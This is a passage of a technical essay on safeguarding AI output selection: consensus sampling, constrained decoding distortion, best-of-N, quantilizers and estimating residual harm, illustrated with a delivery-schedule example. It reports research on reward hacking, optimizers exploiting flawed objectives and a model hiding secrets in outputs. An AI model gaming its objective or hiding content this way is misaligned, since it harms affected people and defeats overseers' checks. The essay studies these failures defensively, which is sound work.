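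Safe models help only if they often assign similar probabilities to the same outputs. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their probabilities, so it is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ after R rounds, or about 35% after ten.

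The overlap between two models can shrink quickly as outputs get longer, even if both models are harmless. Suppose two models draft the same schedules except for the order of stops within 40 neighbouring pairs, and each model chooses the order of each pair independently. If one model puts the northern stop first 60% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time, they overlap by about 20%. If the figures are 90% and 10%, the overlap is about 2 in 10 billion, and an attacker who controls the third model can make the algorithm abstain practically every time. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments on copyright protection in which even models trained by the same method had little overlap. They propose aiming several models at one shared target distribution, for example a small trusted model's distribution restricted to valid answers.

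The two consensus sampling experiments avoid the problem. In the first, three sources produced strings of 64 random bits, and one of them hid a secret in its strings. The algorithm suppressed longer secrets more strongly because the safe sources seldom produced them by chance. The second experiment used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, with 30 prompts. One of the three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture, so picking a source at random would return a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no tampered pictures. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

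The image test was easy, by the paper's own account. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the tampered source was conspicuous because it gave its own picture a probability of one. The results confirm that the algorithm behaves as expected from the theory, but they provide little evidence about independently trained models.

For the firm, the more serious limit is that all three models may miss the same harm. If they learned from the same dispatchers and 0.2% of each model's drafts overwork drivers, the guarantee for ten rounds is only that overwork stays below 2%. Agreement between the models protects much better against sabotage than against a failure they share.

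A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), argues that the original algorithm abstains too often, and that unsafe models can make it accept a larger share of harmful outputs by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. It proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. After R failures, the new algorithm shortlists the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the highest total probability under the models most likely to produce it. The paper reports safer outputs than the original algorithm at a similar speed. But this forced choice adds (1 − Z)ᴿ times the chance that the choice is harmful to the risk bound, where Z is the chance of acceptance in one round. The paper treats this term as negligible, which is reasonable only when the models overlap well. If Z is 2% and R is 10, the algorithm makes a forced choice in 82%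 of cases, and the firm would probably do better to call the dispatcher than to use that choice.

### Blocking forbidden steps one at a time

Rejection sampling discards most of its drafts, so designers often apply the filter while the model is still writing. At each step, the software removes every token (a short piece of text) that would make a valid output impossible, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one. The first output always passes the filter, but it is drawn from the wrong distribution, because the valid outputs don't keep the relative probabilities they had under the original model.

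Suppose a schedule begins with either route A or route B, and the base distribution picks each half the time. Every continuation of B passes the verifier, but only one continuation of A does. That continuation has probability 0.001 given A, and it meets its deadlines by keeping a driver at the wheel for sixteen hours. This harmful schedule therefore has probability 0.0005 in the base distribution.

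Rejection sampling accepts 0.5 of all drafts through B and another 0.0005 through A. The acceptance probability p is therefore 0.5005, and the harmful schedule is chosen 0.0005/0.5005, or about 0.1%, of the time. Under step-by-step blocking, the model can still choose A, and does so half the time, because A can lead to an accepted schedule. The blocking then removes every continuation except the harmful one, so the firm runs the harmful schedule 50% of the time.

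The amplification factor is 2 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Blocking multiplies an output's probability by 1/(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ), where Zₜ is the share of the probability that the filter leaves at step t. Here Z₁ is 1 and Z₂ is 0.001. The factor is largest for outputs whose beginnings usually lead to failure. If the loophole had come after B, its factor would have been 1, and blocking would have been safer than rejection sampling. A firm that doesn't know where its loopholes are can't count on that. As shown earlier, no rule that always returns a verified output has a worst-case factor below 1/p.

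This problem is well known in grammar-constrained generation, which forces a model to write valid code or structured data. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) showed that step-by-step blocking distorts the model's distribution. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate this with a grammar that accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. A model that assigns equal probability to every five-digit binary string should produce 00000 one time in 17, but with blocking it does so half the time. Lipkin and colleagues describe a model that may not use words longer than five letters and has already written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every token so far was allowed, but the model now has no sensible way to continue.

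Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that blocking is harmless exactly when, at each step, all the allowed tokens are equally likely to lead to a valid output. They measured the distortion in other cases using total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. With Qwen3-8B and a grammar of balanced brackets, the distance between the distribution produced by blocking and the restricted distribution was 0.996. Some set of outputs therefore had a probability of at most 0.4% under one distribution and at least 99.6% under the other. For small sets of JSON records, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. Widely used software for running language models applies this type of blocking, so a developer who asks for valid output will often get the distorted distribution without knowing it.

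Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has a similar safeguard called a shield, which blocks unsafe actions one at a time while the system acts. If the shield rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions, the same formula gives the amplification. ARIA's original plan was similar, in that it withheld from the learner any action the verifier would reject. A robot can't easily take back an action and start again, so blocking is often the only option, and the designer has to keep the system out of situations where only strange actions are safe.

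### Repairing the distortion

The exact correction is to multiply each token's base probability, at every step, by the chance that a draft continuing from that token will pass. In the example, A gets 0.5 × 0.001 and B gets 0.5 × 1, which restores the 0.1%. But Nie and colleagues prove that computing this chance exactly is intractable for grammars in general, so practical methods have to estimate it or work around it.

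*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a form of rejection sampling that uses each failure to adjust later draws. After a failure, CARS records every forbidden continuation it could have taken along the way and subtracts its probability from all later draws. If the failure went through A, CARS removes A's forbidden continuations, as blocking would, but also reduces the probability of choosing A. Accepted outputs still follow the restricted distribution exactly. When the researchers generated inputs for software testing, a simpler method that excludes only the failures already encountered sometimes still rejected over 99% of drafts after 1,000 samples. With CARS, the rejection rate fell to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples.

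This efficiency can weaken the guarantee for a system that relies on a limit of R draws, because the amplification stays below R only if every draw comes from the unmodified base distribution. If CARS had ruled out nearly all the firm's failing drafts after its first attempt, its second would almost always succeed, and two draws would give a factor near 50 instead of 2. CARS also works best when a checker can tell early that no completion of an unfinished draft would pass. Grammars usually allow this, but a verifier that searches for a proof about a whole week of deliveries may not.

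Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a draft written with blocking and revise it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each revision, the algorithm cuts the draft at a random point and rewrites the rest with blocking. It then switches to the new draft with a probability that depends on how likely each draft is under the base model, corrected for how likely blocking is to produce each one. Every draft is valid, and the distribution of drafts converges to the restricted distribution. The number of revisions needed depends on the problem, and the developer has no simple way to tell when to stop.

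Lipkin and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several drafts in parallel. Each draft has a weight that falls whenever the filter removes most of the probability, and the algorithm replaces low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict from the grammar checker's state whether a draft will end up valid. On average, the KL divergence of their method's outputs from the restricted distribution was one-fifth to one-quarter of that for plain blocking, and the method took at most 1.25 times as long.

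Applied to the example with routes A and B, the methods give these results.

| Method | Chance of the harmful schedule |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, with or without CARS | 0.1% |
| Step-by-step blocking | 50% |
| Markov chain, 10 revisions that each start from scratch | 0.15% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 drafts side by side | 0.2% |
| Learned correction that puts A's pass rate at 1% instead of 0.1% | 1% |

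The approximate methods remove nearly all of the distortion here, but they are sensitive to small errors. With the learned correction, an error of less than one percentage point in the predicted pass rate makes the harmful schedule ten times as likely. Özgü and colleagues trained each correction on 1,000 drafts, enough to get the common cases right but too few to measure pass rates near 0.1%. Those rare cases matter most for safety because, when a beginning almost never leads to a valid output, blocking gives the few valid ones the largest factors.

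### Blocking on predicted safety

Value-filtered decoding, proposed in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026), also looks ahead. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict the probability that the finished response will be safe. The system draws candidate tokens and takes the first whose predicted probability is at least a threshold c. With a threshold of 0.5, it would never choose route A in the example, since 99.9% of the drafts that begin with A fail.

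Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are correct, the filter can only increase the expected safety of a response. They also prove a limit on how often it changes responses that would have been safe anyway. If the base model responds safely 90% of the time to every prompt and c is 0.5, the filter changes at most 11% of the safe responses. On three sets of test prompts, the share of harmless responses rose from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. The same language model supplied the safety labels for training and evaluated the results, so any harm it fails to detect is missing from both the labels and the results.

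The limit on interference only weakly controls unmodeled harm. In the example with 90% safe responses, the filter may change up to 20% of responses, counting the unsafe ones. The theorem doesn't restrict what the changed responses become, so a harm that the network wasn't trained to recognise could become up to 20 percentage points more common, even if it started at 0.2%. The system also can't abstain. If every candidate token falls below the threshold, it picks the best one and continues.

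### Training a model to pass more often

Developers can also reduce the compute that rejection sampling needs by training the drafting model. Ideally the trained model would produce the restricted distribution directly, but Kim and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. Their theorem covers autoregressive models, which write one token at a time and can compute the next token's probabilities quickly. It assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

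In the proof, a model writes a puzzle and then a guess at its solution, and a filter accepts only correct guesses. The restricted distribution therefore contains only solvable puzzles. A model that reproduced this distribution token by token would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution before starting to write it, so anyone could use the model to tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones quickly. Ordinary fine-tuning also can't reproduce the distribution exactly, because it never reduces the probability of a forbidden token to exactly zero.

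Kim and colleagues therefore combine training with rejection sampling in a method called GUARD. They train a proposal, a model P′ whose outputs are close to the restricted distribution, and then draw from it until a draft passes. If p′ is the proposal's pass rate, the earlier identity for KL divergence gives

KL(P(· | S) ‖ P′) = KL(P(· | S) ‖ P′(· | S)) + log(1/p′)

The left side measures how far the proposal is from the restricted distribution. The first term on the right measures the distortion that remains after filtering, and the second reflects the extra sampling that rejected drafts require. Neither term can be negative, so training that reduces the left side lowers the upper bound on both.

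In the first experiment, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing", and training raised its pass rate from 0.23% to 41.6%. In the second, a version of GPT-2 had to give a very happy last sentence to a story with a sad opening, and its pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. In both cases, the filtered outputs stayed close to the restricted distribution.

Asking for the required result in the prompt also raised the pass rate without any training, but it distorted the outputs far more. The prompted model put "amazing" near the start of the text, while under the restricted distribution the word appeared fairly evenly throughout. Its stories turned cheerful too early. Its texts also shared more five-token sequences with one another, scoring 0.156 on a measure of this overlap, compared with 0.040 for the trained proposal and 0.032 for the restricted distribution. The most effective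 method used the prompt only at the start of training, when the model would otherwise have produced almost no valid examples to learn from.

A high pass rate can give a false sense of safety. Filtering the trained proposal P′ multiplies the probability of each accepted output by 1/p′, where p′ is the pass rate. But this factor is relative to P′, and the firm's reasons for trusting its drafts concerned the original distribution P. Suppose the firm trains its drafting model until half the drafts pass, which lowers the factor from 50 to 2. If training has made the model use long shifts to pass, and 5% of its drafts are now loopholes, then loopholes make up 10% of accepted drafts. That is 2,500 times their 0.004% share of drafts under P.

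Even perfect training would not remove the original amplification. If the proposal model matched the restricted distribution exactly, every schedule would pass the filter, and the amplification factor relative to that model would be 1. But 0.2% of the schedules would still overwork the drivers, because the model would now reproduce the fifty-fold increase that the filter had caused.

A small KL divergence also doesn't rule out a large increase in loopholes. If the filtered proposal raised the share of loopholes from 0.2% to 10% and scaled everything else down evenly, the distortion term in the identity would be only about 0.1 nats. To keep a guarantee relative to its original drafts, the firm would have to compare P′(x) with P(x) for the schedules it is about to run, and reject those that training has made much more likely.

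## What an objective does to the choice among accepted outputs

A random draw ignores cost, which few firms would accept for long. Some of the delivery firm's 20,000 accepted schedules cost thousands of pounds less than others, so it will want to rank them by cost and choose from among the cheapest. This leaves every certificate valid, and the cap on the risk of an insulin shortage still holds, but there is no such cap on the loophole share.

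### Drawing from the top of the verified set

Let U be the objective, here low delivery cost. Suppose the firm ranks the accepted schedules by U, keeps the top fraction q, and draws from those in proportion to their base probabilities. This is a quantilizer whose base is the restricted distribution. Verification has already divided each surviving probability by p, and the second cut divides it by q as well. An output that survives both has probability

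P(x) / (pq)

so the amplification factor is 1/(pq). At worst every loophole survives the second cut, which gives

loophole share ≤ min(1, λ/q)

For the firm, p is 2% and λ is 0.2%.

| The firm draws from | Schedules | Amplification factor | Highest possible loophole share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted schedules | 20,000 | 50 | 0.2% |
| The cheapest tenth | 2,000 | 500 | 2% |
| The cheapest hundredth | 200 | 5,000 | 20% |
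| The cheapest 0.2% | 40 | 25,000 | 100% |

The bottom row reaches 100% because the firm has exactly 40 loopholes, which could fill all 40 places. The bound reaches 100% much sooner when λ is higher. If λ is 11%, the share of wrong patches estimated for SWE-bench Verified, the bound is 100% at the top ninth.

If the firm always runs the cheapest schedule, the factor is one over that schedule's base probability. Here that is a million, but only because the example has a million drafts. If the drafts also specified departure times to the second, there would be far more of them and the factor would be larger. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that in a continuous space every individual action has probability zero, so a rule that settles on one action can do unlimited hidden harm. This includes apparent compromises, such as maximizing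 a weighted sum of the score and the similarity to human behaviour, because they also settle on one action.

Real systems usually draw N drafts, discard those that fail the check, and return the highest-scoring one left, rather than ranking a whole distribution. This method is called best-of-N. As with the earlier limit of R draws, no output can become more than N times as likely as under the base distribution. Best-of-500 has the same worst-case factor as drawing from the cheapest tenth, because 500 drafts contain about ten accepted schedules and the firm takes the best of them. The chance of running a loophole can't exceed the chance that the N drafts contain one, 1 − (1 − P(L))ᴺ. For the firm this is 2% with 500 drafts, 18% with 5,000 and 63% with 25,000. Spending more on computing to find cheaper schedules therefore also raises the limit on unmodeled harm.

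### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded evaluations of the world because they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", as a footnote explains. A schedule can completely satisfy a clause that caps the chance of a shortage at 1 in 1,000, and lowering the chance further doesn't satisfy the clause any better. The objective "deliver as cheaply as possible" gives the search no stopping point, since a cheaper schedule may always exist.

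Ranking the accepted schedules by cost brings back the unbounded goal that the specification had kept out, and pushes the choice toward gaps in the specification. The verifier has already rejected schedules that save money by letting vaccines get warm, so the remaining savings come from real efficiency or from harms that nobody specified.

The firm could instead write cost into the specification as a threshold, say a weekly bill under £40,000. A schedule can satisfy this completely, so the footnote's condition holds. But if only one accepted schedule in a hundred is that cheap, the pass rate falls from 2% to 0.02% and the factor rises to 5,000, the same as if the firm had drawn from the cheapest hundredth. A threshold that half the accepted schedules meet would give a factor of 100 and a loophole share of at most 0.4%. A satisfiable specification therefore reduces the pressure only insofar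 as many outputs satisfy it. A threshold still has the advantage that people choose it in advance, and the system stops there even if it has computing power to spare.

### When loopholes score well

The worst case in the table requires schedules that exploit a loophole to be cheaper than nearly every schedule that doesn't. This is quite plausible for overwork, since longer shifts need fewer drivers and vans. In general, outputs that exploit loopholes rank near the top when ignoring the unmodeled harm improves the score. The same people often write the specification and the objective, so whatever they forgot in one is likely to be missing from the other.

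The share of loopholes also grows under a less extreme ranking. Suppose the savings of honest schedules follow a normal distribution, and those of loopholes follow the same distribution shifted up by two standard deviations. Loopholes then make up about 1.5% of the cheapest tenth of schedules, 7% of the cheapest hundredth and 17% of the cheapest 0.2%. The single cheapest schedule has about a 59% chance of being a loophole.

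*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this arrangement for language models. A learned safety filter removes some of the N sampled responses, a learned reward model scores the rest, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The paper calls it safety hacking when that response passes the filter but is unsafe. The probability of safety hacking approaches one as N grows if there is a rising score threshold above which the expected number of safe accepted responses goes to zero and the expected number of unsafe accepted responses goes to infinity. For instance, if one response in 100 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe response, best-of-100 returns such a response 63% of the time and best-of-500 does so 99% of the time.

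A very accurate filter does not prevent safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the filter wrongly accepts a fraction ε of all drafts, and the average errors of both models shrink towards zero along with ε. Even then, generating a few times 1/ε drafts makes safety hacking nearly certain. With a better filter, the system needs more drafts before it fails.

In the toy simulation, 39% of drafts are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejects the rest. The unsafe drafts have lower true quality, 0.2 against 0.8, but the reward model's errors on them are five times as large. When the output is chosen by reward model score, the share of returned outputs that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true quality falls from 0.79 to 0.20. With a random choice among the accepted drafts, the unsafe share stays near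 its one-draft level however many drafts there are.

The experiment with real models found an effect much smaller than the theoretical limit. The researchers drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful test prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used a reward model called Beaver to rank those that passed. A separate classifier judged 9.1% of the selected responses unsafe with one response drawn per prompt, and 13.4% with 256. Of that 13.4%, 11.7 percentage points came from prompts where the filter had also accepted safe responses but an unsafe one scored higher. These results come from adversarial prompts, an imperfect filter and a modest number of responses per prompt.

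### When optimization is harmless or useful

When the same researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and changed nothing else, the unsafe share fell to 6.8% at 256 drafts. The filter made the same mistakes with both models, but Skywork gave the unsafe responses lower scores relative to the safe ones.

The firm would see the same reversal if it paid double for overtime. Schedules with sixteen-hour shifts would be expensive, and if all 40 fell in the costlier half of the ranking, drawing from the cheaper half would eliminate them. Using an objective can therefore exclude a harm that the specification missed, provided the harm also worsens the output's score on that objective. The firm can't rely on this for harms it hasn't thought of, because schedules with those harms may rank differently. A good result with a given number of drafts doesn't guarantee a good result with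 more, since harmful schedules may be more common at the very top of the ranking than just below it.

Optimization is also acceptable if the hidden losses are small. In Carey's framework, an action's performance is the explicit reward U plus an implicit reward I that the designer never wrote down. The designer knows only that human demonstrations have an average implicit reward of at least −k, which assumes that the demonstrators do not often make the mistakes the designer forgot to mention. If I can be negative but never positive, Taylor's theorems apply, and a quantilizer gives the best guarantee, which is the average U of the actions in the top fraction q, minus k/q.

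If instead no action loses more than c through the implicit reward, but hidden benefits have no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either always taking the top action, which secures its score minus c, or imitating the demonstrations. Nothing in between does better, because a rare, enormous benefit could keep the demonstrations' average acceptable while almost every other action loses c. A low average loss therefore doesn't rule out a loss of c across the top fraction.

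The firm's case is the one with harms and no hidden benefits. Suppose a week of overwork does £100,000 of damage. With a loophole share of 0.2%, a random accepted schedule does £200 of unmodeled damage on average, so k is £200. Suppose also that savings relative to the average accepted schedule are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £2,000.

| Fraction drawn from, q | Average saving | Worst-case average damage, k/q | Guaranteed net gain |
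|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £0 | £200 | −£200 |
| 50% | £1,600 | £400 | £1,200 |
| 20% | £2,800 | £1,000 | £1,800 |
| 10% | £3,500 | £2,000 | £1,500 |
| 5% | £4,100 | £4,000 | £100 |
| 1% | £5,300 | £20,000 | −£14,700 |

A firm using a quantilizer mostly runs mediocre schedules if q is too high, and may run little except loopholes if q is too low. The guarantee is best when q is near 20%, because savings grow slowly as q shrinks, while the worst-case damage doubles each time q halves. If overwork did only £1,000 of damage, the firm should run the cheapest schedule, which would save about £8,000 and lose at most £1,000.

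However, the best q depends on λ, which the firm doesn't know. If all it knows is that loopholes make up at most 10% of accepted schedules, k could be £10,000, and every row of the table would then show a guaranteed loss. The least bad choice would be the plain random draw or the human dispatcher. For some objectives, no q works, because every high score comes with a high hidden cost. If long shifts are the only way to cut the bill, the ranking is useless to the firm at any q.

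The firm could instead draw at random from all schedules that cost within 5% of the cheapest. This avoids mediocre choices but doesn't limit the amplification factor, because the band might contain only three schedules, all of them loopholes. Capping the objective at a level that many safe outputs reach works much better. If savings beyond £3,000 don't count, about 1,340 accepted schedules tie for first place, and a random choice among them is a loophole at most 3% of the time.

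Maximizing U works when U stays close to true value among the highest-scoring outputs. Average agreement is a poor guide to whether it does. An objective can match people's judgement on 99% of schedules and still be wrong about the few hundred cheapest, which are the only ones a firm will use if it always picks from the highest-scoring schedules.

### Quantilizers trained on demonstrations

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose objectives could be exploited. In Mountain Car, a car must climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but the objective rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must keep moving forward without falling, but the objective rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the objective was the game's score, and Carey assumed the designer would dislike a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers to collect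 points indefinitely.

For each task, Carey compared three kinds of agent. The optimizer used reinforcement learning to maximize the objective. The imitator learned to copy human play from 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. The quantilizers learned the same way, but only from the highest-scoring fraction q of those attempts, with q between 1% and 50%.

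The optimizers all exploited their objectives. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better than the optimizers in all three tasks by the true measure of success, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q at 1% clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

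The theory had predicted a different order. Only Video Pinball satisfied the condition for a guarantee, since the bumper trick can make the true score worse than the objective but never better. Carey mentions two sources of error that the theory leaves out: the agents see a sample of human play instead of the full distribution, and they copy it imperfectly. These errors probably matter a lot, because the top 1% of the recordings is only about 38 attempts for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. A firm that filters finished drafts doesn't have this problem, because it runs the selected schedule itself, not a copy. The experiments are small and old, and they support the claim that quantilizing beats imitation much less strongly than the claim that it is safer than maximizing a flawed objective.

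### Reward hacking at inference time

Best-of-N has since become a common way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it, and a convenient setting for studying the same problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring draft is often one that the reward model overrated.

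They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. They call the last pattern reward hacking and its turning point the hacking threshold, before which extra drafts improve true quality.

In one experiment, the reward model scored 95% of responses correctly, but in the top 5%, higher scores meant lower true quality. Starting at roughly 50 drafts, a gentler selection rule achieved about 10% more true quality than plain best-of-N, because the highest-scoring of 50 drafts falls in that top 5% 92% of the time.

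A second experiment used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong in some runs. Some of these models showed the rise and fall. Others conflicted with the larger model from the start, and in those cases it was best not to select at all.

Soft best-of-N, the gentler rule in the first experiment, draws at random from the N drafts but favours those with high scores. The paper also proposes Best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of drafts at random around a chosen average, and HedgeTune, which finds the best setting for either method. HedgeTune needs a sample of outputs with their true scores. This requirement is reasonable when a slower, more expensive judge is available, but it is a serious limitation for unmodeled harm. A firm that doesn't know about overwork will leave it out of the true scores too, and the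 setting HedgeTune finds will then favour high scores too strongly.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score of any response about which the reward model seems uncertain. This should help against outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. It probably does little against overwork, since a long shift is fairly ordinary input for a model that only estimates cost.

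Wachi and colleagues instead limit how far the final choice can move from a random accepted output. Their measure, C, is the average factor by which selection raises an output's probability relative to the restricted distribution, taken over the outputs that the system finally returns. They prove that the loophole share is then at most

λ + √((C − 1) × λ × (1 − λ))

whatever the number of drafts. For rare harms this is a weaker promise than a quantilizer's. With λ at 0.2% and C at 10, the limit is 13.6%. A quantilizer with q at 10% also has a C of 10, but it caps the factor for every output, not only the average, and so keeps the loophole share to 2%.

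Regularized selection can be less safe than plain best-of-N. With the Skywork reward model, the regularized method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at 256 drafts, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. When a reward model happens to rank unsafe outputs lower, reducing its influence makes those outputs more likely to be selected.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How inaccurate a ranking is among its highest-scored outputs depends on how often its errors are extreme. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth and financial returns are the usual examples, while heights have light tails.

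When the sum of two independent quantities is very large and one has a much heavier tail, most of the sum nearly always comes from the heavy-tailed one. Suppose the true value, V, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the expected true value of an output with a given score, first if the errors follow the same normal distribution and then if they follow a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

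| Score, U | Expected true value, light-tailed errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

When errors are light-tailed, half of every extra point of score comes from V. A score of 20 indicates an enormous error if errors are heavy-tailed, and it gives almost no information about V.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and have very light tails, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues remark that conditioning on a high score could model an agent that takes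 random acceptable actions, so these theorems apply directly to quantilizers.

They also prove that a penalty on KL divergence can't prevent the failure. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero. It behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. KL divergence showed the same weakness earlier, when one favoured schedule became 10,000 times more likely with almost no increase in divergence.

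These theorems describe a milder failure than the name suggests. If the errors are unrelated to true value, extreme selection is equivalent to picking an accepted schedule at random, so the loophole share returns to λ and the firm's effort is wasted without increasing the harm. Loopholes dominate only if the errors are larger or more extreme on loopholes than on other outputs, as they were in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues. This is normal for unmodeled harm, because the error in a cost ranking is the harm that the ranking leaves out.

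Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In one of their examples, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the true value is smallest. Strong selection then drives the expected true value down to its minimum instead of back to the average. When both quantities are normally distributed, selection keeps increasing true value as long as true value varies more than the error does, even if the two are correlated. But light tails alone don't make an objective safe to maximize. By the paper's formula, if true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and the covariance between them is −1.5, each additional point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point.

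The evidence on real reward models is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models from the period and found scores consistent with light tails, including on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They acknowledge that earlier experiments had found true quality falling under strong selection, and think the likely explanation is dependence between error and true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reads the theory as suggesting that relative tail thickness mainly determines whether optimization helps or harms. Given Majka and El-Mhamdi's results, dependence seems to matter at least as much.

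*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts selection to the tail, estimating from the sampled scores how heavy it is for each prompt. The method behaves like best-of-N when the tail is light and moves towards cautious selection when it is heavy, and it did better than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. But it measures the tail of the whole score, which could be heavy because some answers really are much better. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-N can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if the correct answers have the dominant tail. To apply this, the firm would have to compare the scores of its loopholes with those of its honest schedules, so it would need to know which schedules were loopholes.

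### Objectives that are almost right

A natural response is to improve the objective until maximizing it is safe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate the objective would have to be. They call an objective catastrophic if every way of optimizing it hard enough leads to the worst outcome by human standards.

In the paper's simplest model, the world has a finite number of states and people regard none of them as perfect. A catastrophic objective can then agree with human values on every state except one. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches, and the objective scores three of the four settings exactly as people would but gives the top score to the one in which the trains collide. With 20,000 schedules, an objective could be right about 19,999 and still select the worst. If people consider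 some states perfect, an objective is catastrophic only if it is wrong about all of those as well as the worst one, so the more states people consider perfect, the more errors it takes to make an objective catastrophic.

In the continuous version, no level of accuracy short of perfection rules out a catastrophic objective. An objective can match human values everywhere except for a spike at the worst state, and the spike can always be made thin enough to escape any test that samples states at random. A third model guarantees that the system's objective includes everything people value and allows errors only in the trade-offs. A restaurant system whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction may still choose the most meals and no satisfaction. The firm would run the same risk if it added drivers' rest to its objective with too small a weight.

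Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They say that the objectives they construct are unnatural, and that estimating how likely training is to produce one would require assumptions about how training picks an objective. The result is still a good reason not to maximize an objective just because it passes accuracy tests. They recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers. In their finite model, if an objective is wrong about one state in 1,000 and the system picks at random from the top 10% of states, it picks a wrongly valued state at most 1% of the time, whereas a maximizer may pick one every time.

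*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through information theory. Unless an astronomical number of bits goes into specifying the objective, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes it causes a catastrophe. With any smaller amount of information, some objective still leads to better results than today's, as long as the system's capabilities are limited enough. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, shows that a useful level of optimization exists, but finding it requires some knowledge of how the objective differs from human values.

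## Estimating the risk that remains

The firm can't choose a safe q, or decide when to hand over to the dispatcher, without an estimate of λ.

### The pass rate

The pass rate p is easy to estimate because the firm only has to count how many drafts the verifier accepts, and nobody has to judge whether a draft is harmful. With 20,000 acceptances in a million independent drafts, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 1.97% to 2.03%, which puts the amplification factor 1/p between 49 and 51. With 20 acceptances in 1,000 drafts, the interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, which puts the factor between 33 and 82. A cautious firm uses the low end of the interval for p, because a smaller p means a larger factor. If the verifier has accepted no drafts, the data give no upper limit on the factor.

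### The rule of three

To estimate λ, someone has to audit outputs against a standard stricter than the specification. For example, an experienced dispatcher might read each schedule and judge whether it would hurt anyone.

Suppose the firm audits n accepted schedules, drawn at random, and finds no harm. If the true loophole share were u, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − u)ⁿ. At 95% confidence the firm can rule out every u that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper limit

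u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the exact formula to calculate that showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean audits.

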